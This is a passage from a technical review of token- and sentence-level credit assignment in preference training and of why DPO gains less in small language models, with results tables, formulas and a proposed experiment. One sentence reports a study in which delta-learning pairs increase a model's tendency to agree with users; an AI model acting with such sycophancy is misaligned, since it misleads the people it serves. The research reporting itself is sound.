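| VeriGate without adding up later steps | 25.3% |
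| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the outcome check priority. With that restriction, even using a single combined score for each solution worked better than GRPO, and credit for separate steps added only about 1 point. The paper's reported gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one are averages of relative improvements. Average scores rose by 3.0 and 1.6 points, and most of the smaller model's gain came from a single test, on which its accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

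Agrawal and colleagues also scored solutions to hard problems with a second step scorer that was not used in training. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.14, and those of the model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.03. This suggests that VeriGate's reasoning was less tailored to one scorer, but both models solved fewer than 2% of these problems.

### Sentence scores inside the DPO loss

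2D-DPO modifies the DPO loss to use judgements of individual sentences, which the plain loss cannot do. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o score every sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, using a separate prompt for each criterion so that one score would not influence another. They then took a weighted average of the five scores to get a single score $q$ for each sentence.

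The method then matches sentences across the two responses. If the shorter response has $N$ sentences, it takes the $N$ best from the chosen response and the $N$ worst from the rejected one, and applies a DPO loss to each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{2D}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(q_{w,k}\, \hat r_{w,k} - q_{l,k}\, \hat r_{l,k}\big)$$

where $\hat r_{w,k}$ and $\hat r_{l,k}$ are the implicit rewards of the two sentences. Suppose the chosen response has sentences with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the rejected one has only two sentences. The sentence with a score of 0.3 then drops out of the loss, so training no longer reinforces a weak sentence just because it belongs to the better response. The weights are less convincing for the rejected response. If both responses use the same scale, its worst sentence has the smallest weight, although that is the sentence training should discourage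 most.

The improvements over DPO were small.

| Model and method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, start | 25.1% | 30.7% | 7.31 |
| Qwen2-7B, DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 7.28 |
| Qwen2-7B, 2D-DPO | 30.3% | 31.5% | 7.43 |
| Llama-3-8B, start | 25.4% | 27.1% | 7.25 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 25.9% | 31.7% | 7.20 |
| Llama-3-8B, 2D-DPO | 27.0% | 32.1% | 7.44 |

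On Arena-Hard, each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, which is larger than either gain. A version that used only the helpfulness scores did slightly worse than the full method. GPT-4o's scores add information about which sentences are good, but every token within a sentence still has the same weight.

### Dividing one reward among sentences

Wu and colleagues also tested redistribution by training GPT-2 to write less toxic text, with an automatic scorer that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. One version received a single reward for the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity score before that sentence minus the score after it. If the score goes from 0 to 0.05, then 0.60, then 0.55, the rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05. They add up to −0.55, the same penalty the whole text would have received, but most of it now falls on the second sentence.

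This is a case of potential-based shaping, so it does not change which text is best, but it still helped the model learn. The average toxicity of the worst of four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward per text and to 0.081 with one per sentence. Per-sentence rewards also produced more fluent text than a single reward, but they required an extra run of the scorer for each sentence.

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a reward first among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. To estimate how much a sentence matters, it replaces the sentence with several alternatives and records how the reward model's score changes. A regression relates these score changes to changes in the sentence's meaning, as measured by a language model's internal representation. A rule from bargaining theory then converts the results into shares of the reward and avoids leaving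 any sentence with almost nothing. Finally, a small network trained along with the language model divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

For example, if a response has a reward of 2 and a sentence has a 30% share, the sentence gets 0.6. A word with 40% of that sentence's share gets 0.24. The shares are always positive, so a false sentence in a good response still gets some reward.

The team used the two-stage method to train Gemma-2-9B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, then compared the result with models trained in other ways. The table shows how often the two-stage model won and lost according to GPT-4o-mini and to a separate reward model. The remaining comparisons were ties.

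| Opponent | GPT-4o-mini, won–lost | Reward model, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| One reward per response | 53.0%–36.5% | 51.1%–39.5% |
| Token rewards from attention (ABC) | 51.5%–38.0% | 48.7%–43.8% |
| Token rewards from Shapley values (SCAR) | 48.1%–43.1% | 45.8%–44.1% |
| Sentence stage only | 54.5%–35.4% | 49.5%–44.6% |
| Token stage only | 48.6%–41.6% | 52.2%–43.5% |

Chen and colleagues argue that people judge meaning by the sentence, so dividing a noisy reward directly among tokens mostly amplifies the noise. In their tests with higher learning rates, the token-only version was less stable early in training than the sentence-only version. The win rates support their argument less. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the two-stage method beat the sentence-only version by slightly more than it beat the model with one reward per response, so dividing the reward by sentence did not by itself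 produce better answers.

### Token credit from a reward model's gradients

An explicit reward model outputs only one score, but it may contain information about which words raised that score. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the score from these embeddings. The gradient of the score shows how small changes to each embedding would raise or lower the score. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses these gradients to adjust GRPO.

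At each position, the gradient gives a rough estimate $v(b)$ of how the score would respond to each candidate token $b$. Let $p(b)$ be the language model's probability for that candidate, and let $C(b)$ be $v(b)$ minus the average of $v$ under those probabilities. If the response contains token $a$, the predicted effect on the score of making $a$ more likely is

$$d = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[p(a)\, C(a) - \sum_b p(b)^2\, C(b)\Big]$$

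The sum is there because raising the probability of one token lowers the others. GRPO's advantage $A$ for the response then gets a weight at each of the $T$ positions:

$$w_t = T\, \frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{A d_s/\tau}}$$

The weights average 1, and the constant $\tau$ controls how uneven they are. In the experiments no weight could exceed 4.

Suppose a model writes "The capital is Sydney" as four tokens. At the last position, it gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, and the reward model scores them +1 and −1. With $\sigma$ and $\tau$ at 1, $d$ is −0.58 for "Sydney". Assume $d$ is zero for the other three tokens, about which the model was nearly certain. If the response has an advantage of −1, "Sydney" gets a weight of 1.49 and the others 0.84 each, so training suppresses the wrong word most. If the response instead had an advantage of +1, "Sydney" would get a weight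 of 0.63, so training would still reinforce the wrong word, but less than the other tokens.

The method gave higher average scores than GRPO in all four settings. The AlpacaEval figures here are not corrected for length.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, weighted | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.4% | 49.6% | 28.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.8% | 73.7% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
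| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 9.7% | 12.6% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.6% | 27.1% | 8.4% | 9.4% |

The gain for Qwen3-14B-Instruct is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the gain for the Base version is large. The extra calculation increased GPU time by 5.7% to 9.1%.

Hu and colleagues also randomly shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, a test that the studies of weighted DPO lack. Shuffling lowered the AlpacaEval win rate of Qwen3-14B-Base from 49.6% to 32.6%, below that of plain GRPO. The benefit therefore depended on which tokens received the large weights, and uneven weights placed at random did harm. This is some of the best evidence that a model trained to score whole responses can provide useful token credit, although the credit comes from an explicit reward model, not DPO's implicit one.

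Two other ways of using the same reward model to assign credit to tokens did not help. Using its gradients to estimate the effect of replacing tokens, without considering the direction of GRPO's update, gave a win rate of 36.4%. RED, which credits each token with the change in the reward model's score when that token is added, had a win rate of just 13.2%. RED is similar to the sentence rewards that worked so well for toxicity. It probably did worse because a toxicity scorer can judge a fragment of text, while a reward model trained on complete responses may give unreliable scores to unfinished ones.

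### Learning from other attempts at the same prompt

PPO's value model has to evaluate a partial response from the prompt and the text so far. For a mathematics problem, this means predicting both the right answer and what the language model is likely to do next. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier by giving the value model other attempts at the same problem, each marked right or wrong. The language model never receives these attempts, so they are needed only in training.

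Suppose the value model's estimate starts at 0.6, drops to 0.2 when the language model uses a wrong formula, and rises to 0.9 when the language model corrects the mistake. The tokens that introduced the formula get a total credit of −0.4, and those that corrected it get +0.7. GRPO would reward the mistake and the correction equally, because the final answer is right.

The value model must not receive the outcome of the attempt it is scoring as input. If it does, it can predict that outcome from the first token, so its estimate never changes and no token gets any credit. When the team tried this, the training error fell to zero and the token values became useless.

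The researchers tested the estimates by sampling eight fresh continuations from each of nine points in 16 solutions and comparing the share that succeeded with the value model's prediction. In the middle third of a solution, the average squared error was 0.29 for an ordinary value model and 0.12 for one that was given other attempts. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25, so the ordinary model did worse there than a constant prediction. Giving the model more attempts helped, but with diminishing returns. Doubling their number reduced the prediction loss by about 10%.

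The team then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 new samples with each method. They tried two versions of PPO, one that relied mainly on the final reward and one that relied entirely on changes in the value model's estimate.

| Training method | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.5% | 45.6% | 80.9% |
| DPO | 14.5% | 46.7% | 82.6% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 58.1% | 85.0% |
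| PPO, ordinary value model, mainly final reward | 17.3% | 55.1% | 83.8% |
| PPO, ordinary value model, only value changes | 11.5% | 47.8% | 80.4% |
| PPO, value model with other attempts, mainly final reward | 16.6% | 57.4% | 83.5% |
| PPO, value model with other attempts, only value changes | 29.3% | 70.3% | 86.9% |

The better value model made little difference when the final reward dominated the training signal. When token credit was the only signal, it produced a large gain, while the ordinary value model did badly. Accurate token credit was therefore very useful here, even though every label applied to a whole solution.

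The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because its value model had already learned from a large collection of problems with 32 labelled attempts each. Training on its 1,024 samples therefore drew on many more outcome labels than DPO's training did. Manvi and colleagues tested only one small model, on mathematics, and kept the value model fixed after training it once.

### Which methods add information

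| Method | Where the finer signal comes from | New judgement of the parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels | People, up to the first error | Yes |
| Span labels | People | Yes |
| 2D-DPO | GPT-4o's scores for each sentence | Yes, from a model |
| VeriGate | A trained step scorer, when all attempts fail | Yes, from a model |
| Sentence rewards for toxicity | The same scorer, run after each sentence | No |
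| S2T-RLHF | The same reward model, run on altered responses | No |
| Reward-model gradients | The same reward model's internal calculations | No |
| In-context value learning | Outcome labels on other attempts | No, but more labels on whole responses |

Collecting new judgements did not reliably bring larger gains. Hu's team improved Qwen3-14B-Base by 12 points on AlpacaEval without new judgements, while using GPT-4o's sentence scores added at most 2.4 points on the length-corrected version of that test. The models and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but developers may be able to get much of the benefit of finer feedback from reward models they already have.

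However, redistributing a reward model's score across a response can only pass on what the model has learned. If the preference data never taught it that a certain dose is dangerous, no way of dividing the score will assign the penalty to the dose. A pharmacist can supply that knowledge by highlighting the number.

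## What holds small models back?

A finer signal helps only if the model can learn from it. Gao and colleagues blamed DPO's weak results in small models on limited capacity and the sparseness of one reward per response. Two other possible explanations don't involve the label itself, namely that other models wrote the text in the preference pairs, or that the training settings did not suit small models.

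| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Sparse labels | A token-level signal restores the gains, and helps small models more than large ones |
| Limited capacity | Gains shrink with size whatever the labels, the text and the settings |
| Pairs from other models | Gains return when the model itself writes both responses |
| Poor tuning | Gains return when developers choose the settings separately for each size |

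Several of these could be true at once, so evidence for one does not rule out the others.

### Small models can gain from plain DPO

Zhao and colleagues used plain DPO as the baseline for Se-DPO, their token-weighting method. Each model wrote its own responses, and ArmoRM ranked them. The table shows scores before and after plain DPO.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
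| Gemma-2-2B | 32.8% to 40.8% | 20.1% to 26.4% | 7.9 to 8.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.8% to 29.6% | 17.1% to 23.2% | 7.0 to 7.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.6% to 40.8% | 21.4% to 36.2% | 7.9 to 8.2 |

On AlpacaEval, the 2B model gained 8.0 points, the 3B model 5.8 and the 8B model 10.2, so one label per pair was evidently enough for small models to improve. Size may still matter, since the 8B model gained more than twice as many points on Arena-Hard as either of the others, but the models also differ in many other ways.

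The results look very different from Gao's, but so do the experiments.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the responses | The model in training | Fixed public datasets |
| Number of pairs | About 60,000 | About 7,000 in DPO-MIX-7K |
| Starting models | Finished instruction-following models | Models fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions |
| Sizes | 2B, 3B and 8B | 0.5B, 1B, 1.8B and 7B |
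| Main evidence on plain DPO | Win rates against GPT-4 | MT-Bench scores |

The choice of test explains part of the contrast. Gemma-2-2B's win rates rose considerably, but its MT-Bench score rose by only 0.1, about as much as that of Gao's 1B student. Gao's team also had GPT-4 compare each student's responses with those of the same student trained with ADPA. The next table shows how many points DPO added to each student's win rate against the ADPA version.

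| Student | DPO-MIX-7K | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Danube3-500M | +0.7 | −1.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | +8.1 | +2.5 |
| Danube2-1.8B | +2.8 | +0.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | +7.2 | +14.6 |

The opponent changes from row to row, so comparisons between model sizes are only rough. Still, the 1B model gained slightly more than the 7B model on DPO-MIX-7K, as it did on MT-Bench.

The evidence of failure is most consistent at around half a billion parameters. Danube3-500M gained nothing overall, and in the daDPO experiments DPO added 0.01 to the MT-Bench score of a 0.5B Qwen model. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025), DPO raised another 0.5B Qwen model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 32.9% to 34.4%, a gain of less than the standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Its length-corrected win rate fell from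 16.4% to 15.0%. Neither Gao's team nor the daDPO team had the small model write both responses in a pair, so these failures don't show that limited capacity was the cause.

### Learning from other models' text

Text from other models can be useful for training even when those models are weaker than the one being trained. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) kept only the UltraFeedback responses from models weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained that model and an 8B Llama model on the remaining pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the 3B model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, but DPO on the same pairs raised it to 59.0. For the 8B model, fine-tuning lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5. The smaller model gained twice as much from DPO as the larger one.

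The team's explanation is that the student learns from a pair's "delta", the difference in quality between the two responses, and can move in the direction of that difference even if it already writes better text than either response. In a demonstration, the 3B model initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO training that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the average barely changed, at 6.1. A 3B model can therefore learn from whole-response labels which feature separates the two responses, at least when the feature is this visible and consistent. It did not learn when to stop adding headings, which fits the criticism that the DPO loss rewards ever-larger margins.

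The team also proved a version of the hypothesis for linear classifiers. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a classifier and the correct one, so that a perfect classifier has $\alpha = 1$. If the student is at $\alpha_0$, the teacher that supplies the chosen labels is at $\alpha_c$ and the weaker teacher is at $\alpha_r$, the useful part of the training signal is

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

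Training helps if the signal exceeds a noise term, which is usually small when the classifiers have many dimensions. With a gap of 0.2 between the teachers, the signal is 0.15 for a student at 0.5 but only 0.038 for a student at 0.9, so weaker students should have more to gain. However, every student in this setting can represent the correct classifier, so the analysis leaves out the limited capacity that might hold a small language model back.

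At a larger scale, the team trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu-3-8B-SFT on responses from two small Qwen models, always treating the 3B model's response as chosen and the 1.5B model's as rejected. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, which used responses from much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements, gave 63.0. GPT-4o judged the 3B model's response better in 80.5% of pairs, so model size was a good substitute for a judge here.

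Two of the 21 pairings of Qwen models the team tried made the student worse. Both paired the 72B model's responses with those of another strong model, either the 32B or the 14B. The student became less likely to produce either response during training, and the team suspects that it learned to avoid behaviour better than its own. A 0.5B student might have this problem more often, because most models that write public preference data are far stronger than it is.

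*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a similar difficulty. The developers first had better models write the responses in their preference data, but this brought no gain over the older data. They did see a gain when they deliberately made the rejected responses worse. They eventually combined GPT-judged pairs with delta-learning pairs, because the two kinds improved different skills.

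### When two models write all the pairs

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that the two-model recipe often fails. The researchers trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on a dataset of responses written by many models and judged by a language model. They then kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from one larger and one smaller model, and repeated this with several such pairs.

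| Source of the pairs | Instruction following | Truthfulness | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, with a judge | +7.79 | +4.53 | +0.60 | +6.29 | +4.80 |
| Two models, no judge (average over pairs) | −0.31 | +0.34 | −1.12 | +0.50 | −0.14 |

The first row is strong evidence that a 1B model can learn from binary labels on fixed data. The team searched over learning rates and values of $\beta$, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the second row. Six other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters also improved on average with the many-model data. When Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the pairs, three of the six got worse. The problem also affected the 7B and 8B models, so it isn't specific to small models.

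The explanation is that two models usually differ in style as well as quality. Suppose the larger model uses some stylistic feature with probability $p_c$ and the smaller one with probability $p_r$. Someone who looked only at that feature, guessing when it was no help, could identify the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, guessing the chosen response from bullet points alone is 75% accurate. More prompts don't reduce this, because the larger model always writes the chosen response. With many models and a judge, a model that often uses bullet points sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so bullet points predict the choice much less well. Adding models without a judge also helped most of the students, but only partly.

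This is a simple failure of token credit, because the labels are mostly right about which response is better but training credits the bullet points. The same recipe can also transfer unwanted behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) links delta-learning pairs on neutral prompts to a greater tendency to agree with users.

### Settings that suit a larger model

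In an older study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues showed how much the right training settings depend on model size. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

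As the models moved away from their reference models, their win rates first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the curves roughly followed a formula from earlier work on RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

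With the same $\beta$, the 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger models did, and its summaries began to deteriorate almost at once. A value of $\beta$ that works at 7B may therefore impose far too weak a penalty at 1B. When the penalty was weak, even the 6.9B model often did best after the first quarter of the data, so a test at the end of training could show a loss in quality where an earlier checkpoint would have shown a gain.

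Better settings would not have removed the difference between sizes, since both larger models clearly outperformed the 1B model across the settings, though part of that gap may have existed before preference training. The length of a response also predicted its implicit reward much better in the 1B model. The team suggests that a model with limited capacity relies on the simplest features of the data. If so, a small model trained on pairwise labels learns the easiest difference between the responses instead of the important one.

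Small models are awkward to tune. A strong penalty keeps them from drifting too far, but at every model size, the implicit reward depended more on length when the penalty was strong.

The usual training statistics are a poor guide to choosing $\beta$. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tested models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, and in all of them the implicit reward was most accurate on preference pairs at the smallest $\beta$, 0.01. But in the Pythia experiments, that accuracy had almost no relation to win rates among models of the same size. A developer who relied on reward accuracy could therefore choose the $\beta$ that lets a small model drift furthest.

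Unequal tuning may also have affected the distillation results. Gao and colleagues tried six weights for each of their own methods but report no such search for the students' DPO runs. However, they chose checkpoints using a separate reward model, which should have limited the damage from training too long.

### Margin losses for a 0.5B model

Yao and colleagues looked for a loss that suits small models better. Their best method, APO-hinge-zero, trains each response towards its own target and then leaves it alone:

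$$\mathcal{L} = \big[m - \beta\, \hat r_\theta(x, y_w)\big]_+ + \big[m + \beta\, \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)\big]_+$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $m$ is the margin. Once the chosen response's reward is high enough, its term is zero and no longer affects training. Each response has its own term, whereas DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

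| Method | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| DPO with a hinge margin | 34.6% | 16.4% |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.0% | 17.1% |

APO-hinge-zero leads DPO by 1.6 points, about one standard deviation, so the results suggest an advantage but don't establish one. The experiments used only one model size, so they also can't show whether the new loss helps small models in particular.

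The team noticed that the log-ratios rarely reached the margin, even late in training, and attributed this to the model's limited capacity. A simpler explanation is their choice of $m = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The implicit reward already contains one factor of $\beta$, so the formula as written applies $\beta$ twice, and a response's log-ratio must reach 100 before its term switches off. Even if the code applied $\beta$ only once, the chosen response would have to become about 22,000 times as likely, which a much larger model might not achieve either.

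### Does a denser signal help small models most?

In Gao's experiments, the token-level signal from ADPA+ helped the smallest model least. With either dataset, it raised the 500M student's MT-Bench score by about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for the larger students. If sparse labels were what held small models back, a token-level signal should help them more than it helps large ones. The students had different teachers, which may account for some of the variation, but the pattern fits limited capacity better than it fits sparse labels.

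Developers also have reason to use a dense signal because it can take less compute. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways to continue training the same 8-billion-parameter model. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and scored higher on all six benchmarks, by 1.4 to 10.0 points, than reinforcement learning, which took 17,920. Both counts start from the shared checkpoint, so they leave out the compute used to train the larger teacher. Distillation also raised the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning did not. The teacher seems to have given the student new abilities as well as making its existing ones more reliable.

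*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also credits distillation from larger models with greatly reducing the cost of the small models in Qwen3-VL, a family that processes images and text. But the report still shows large differences between sizes on a newer version of Arena-Hard, where the 2B, 4B and 8B models won 6.4%, 30.4% and 46.3% of comparisons. Their scores on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions, were much closer together, at 68.2, 82.3 and 83.7. Both sets of results reflect all of the models' training, including how much they learned before any distillation.

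Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, studied where to use a limited supply of problems with checkable answers. They got a better 1.7B student by training an 8B teacher on the problems with reinforcement learning and distilling it into the student than by applying GRPO to the student directly. They recommend using reinforcement learning on the student only after distillation. A model can learn from a sparse reward only if it occasionally finds a good answer, and a small model may need help first.

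Feng and colleagues instead trained the small model first, mainly to save computation. Reinforcement learning on the 1.5B teacher took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs, and would have taken twice as long on the 7B student. Transferring what the teacher had learned to the student took only four hours on eight GPUs. The transfer improved the larger model, so the 1.5B model must have learned something generally useful from sparse rewards. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a token-level counterpart of delta learning, in which using the difference between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B raised a stronger student's average mathematics score by 6.0 points.

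### How much capacity matters

Limited capacity is the hardest explanation to test, because small models usually differ from large ones in other ways. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) concludes that preference tuning works only when the model and the dataset are both large enough. In its sonnet-writing experiment, DPO added little to supervised fine-tuning. But the experiment used between 65 and 325 preference pairs, which might have been too few for a model of any size.

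*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measures the computation needed to reach a fixed safety target, using the same recipe for Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. This is a better way to measure the effect of size than comparing scores after a fixed amount of training. The computation needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew in proportion to $N^{0.48}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Since the computation per training example grows roughly in proportion to $N$, larger models must have needed fewer examples. On this estimate, the smallest model needed about 13 times as many examples as the largest.

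For false answers, models of every size needed almost the same amount of computation, which implies an even bigger difference in the number of examples they needed. Much of that result depended on the smaller models starting with more errors, so small models may need more labels partly because they have more to correct. The pilot used two-choice questions and trained only a small number of added parameters, so its exponents may not apply to DPO on long responses.

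Views of what counts as too small have also changed. Canale cites earlier work in which RLHF made models below about 10 billion parameters less capable and models with 13 and 52 billion more capable. By that standard, every model in Zhao's experiments would have been too small to benefit.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the labels, the source of the text and the help from a teacher separately at several model sizes. An experiment that did so could use Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each starting from the same instruction data. All would train on the same prompts, under every combination of the following options.

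| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Label density | Which response is better; one score for each response; a score for every token |
| Data source | The student's own responses; responses from a varied set of other models |
| Teacher access | Scores from a model of the student's size; scores from a 72B model |

All the scoring models would learn from the same human pairwise labels, so no condition would have extra human judgements. The middle option for label density, a single score per response, is included because token scores also show how much better one response is than the other. If each response's token scores add up to its single score, any improvement over the middle option must come from where the scores fall within the response.

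The same judge should label both data sources. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) did this by relabeling UltraFeedback's responses with PairRM. Matching the average difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses across the two sources would also help. Otherwise, the student's own text might do better only because its pairs differed more in quality.

Twelve combinations of options and four model sizes make 48 conditions. Trying five values of $\beta$ and three learning rates in each would take 720 runs, and repeating the best setting with three random seeds would bring the total to 864. A plain DPO run on a 3B model took Zhao and colleagues 97 minutes. At that speed, the whole experiment would take about 58 days on one such machine, plus the time to write and score the responses. The 7B models and token-level methods would take longer, but a well-equipped laboratory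 could run the experiment.

The tuning runs would show how much of the gap between the 0.5B and 7B models comes from tuning. If the gap is 10 points when both use the settings that suit the 7B model, but 4 points when each uses its own best settings, tuning accounts for 6 points. A gap that remains when the student trains on its own text, with token-level scores and a strong teacher, would be the best evidence of limited capacity.

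Running a planted-error test on every trained model would show how the results relate to token credit. A small model might locate errors as well as a large one but still be unable to write better answers. Or it might give most of the credit to length and formatting, in which case finer labels or more varied pairs could still help.
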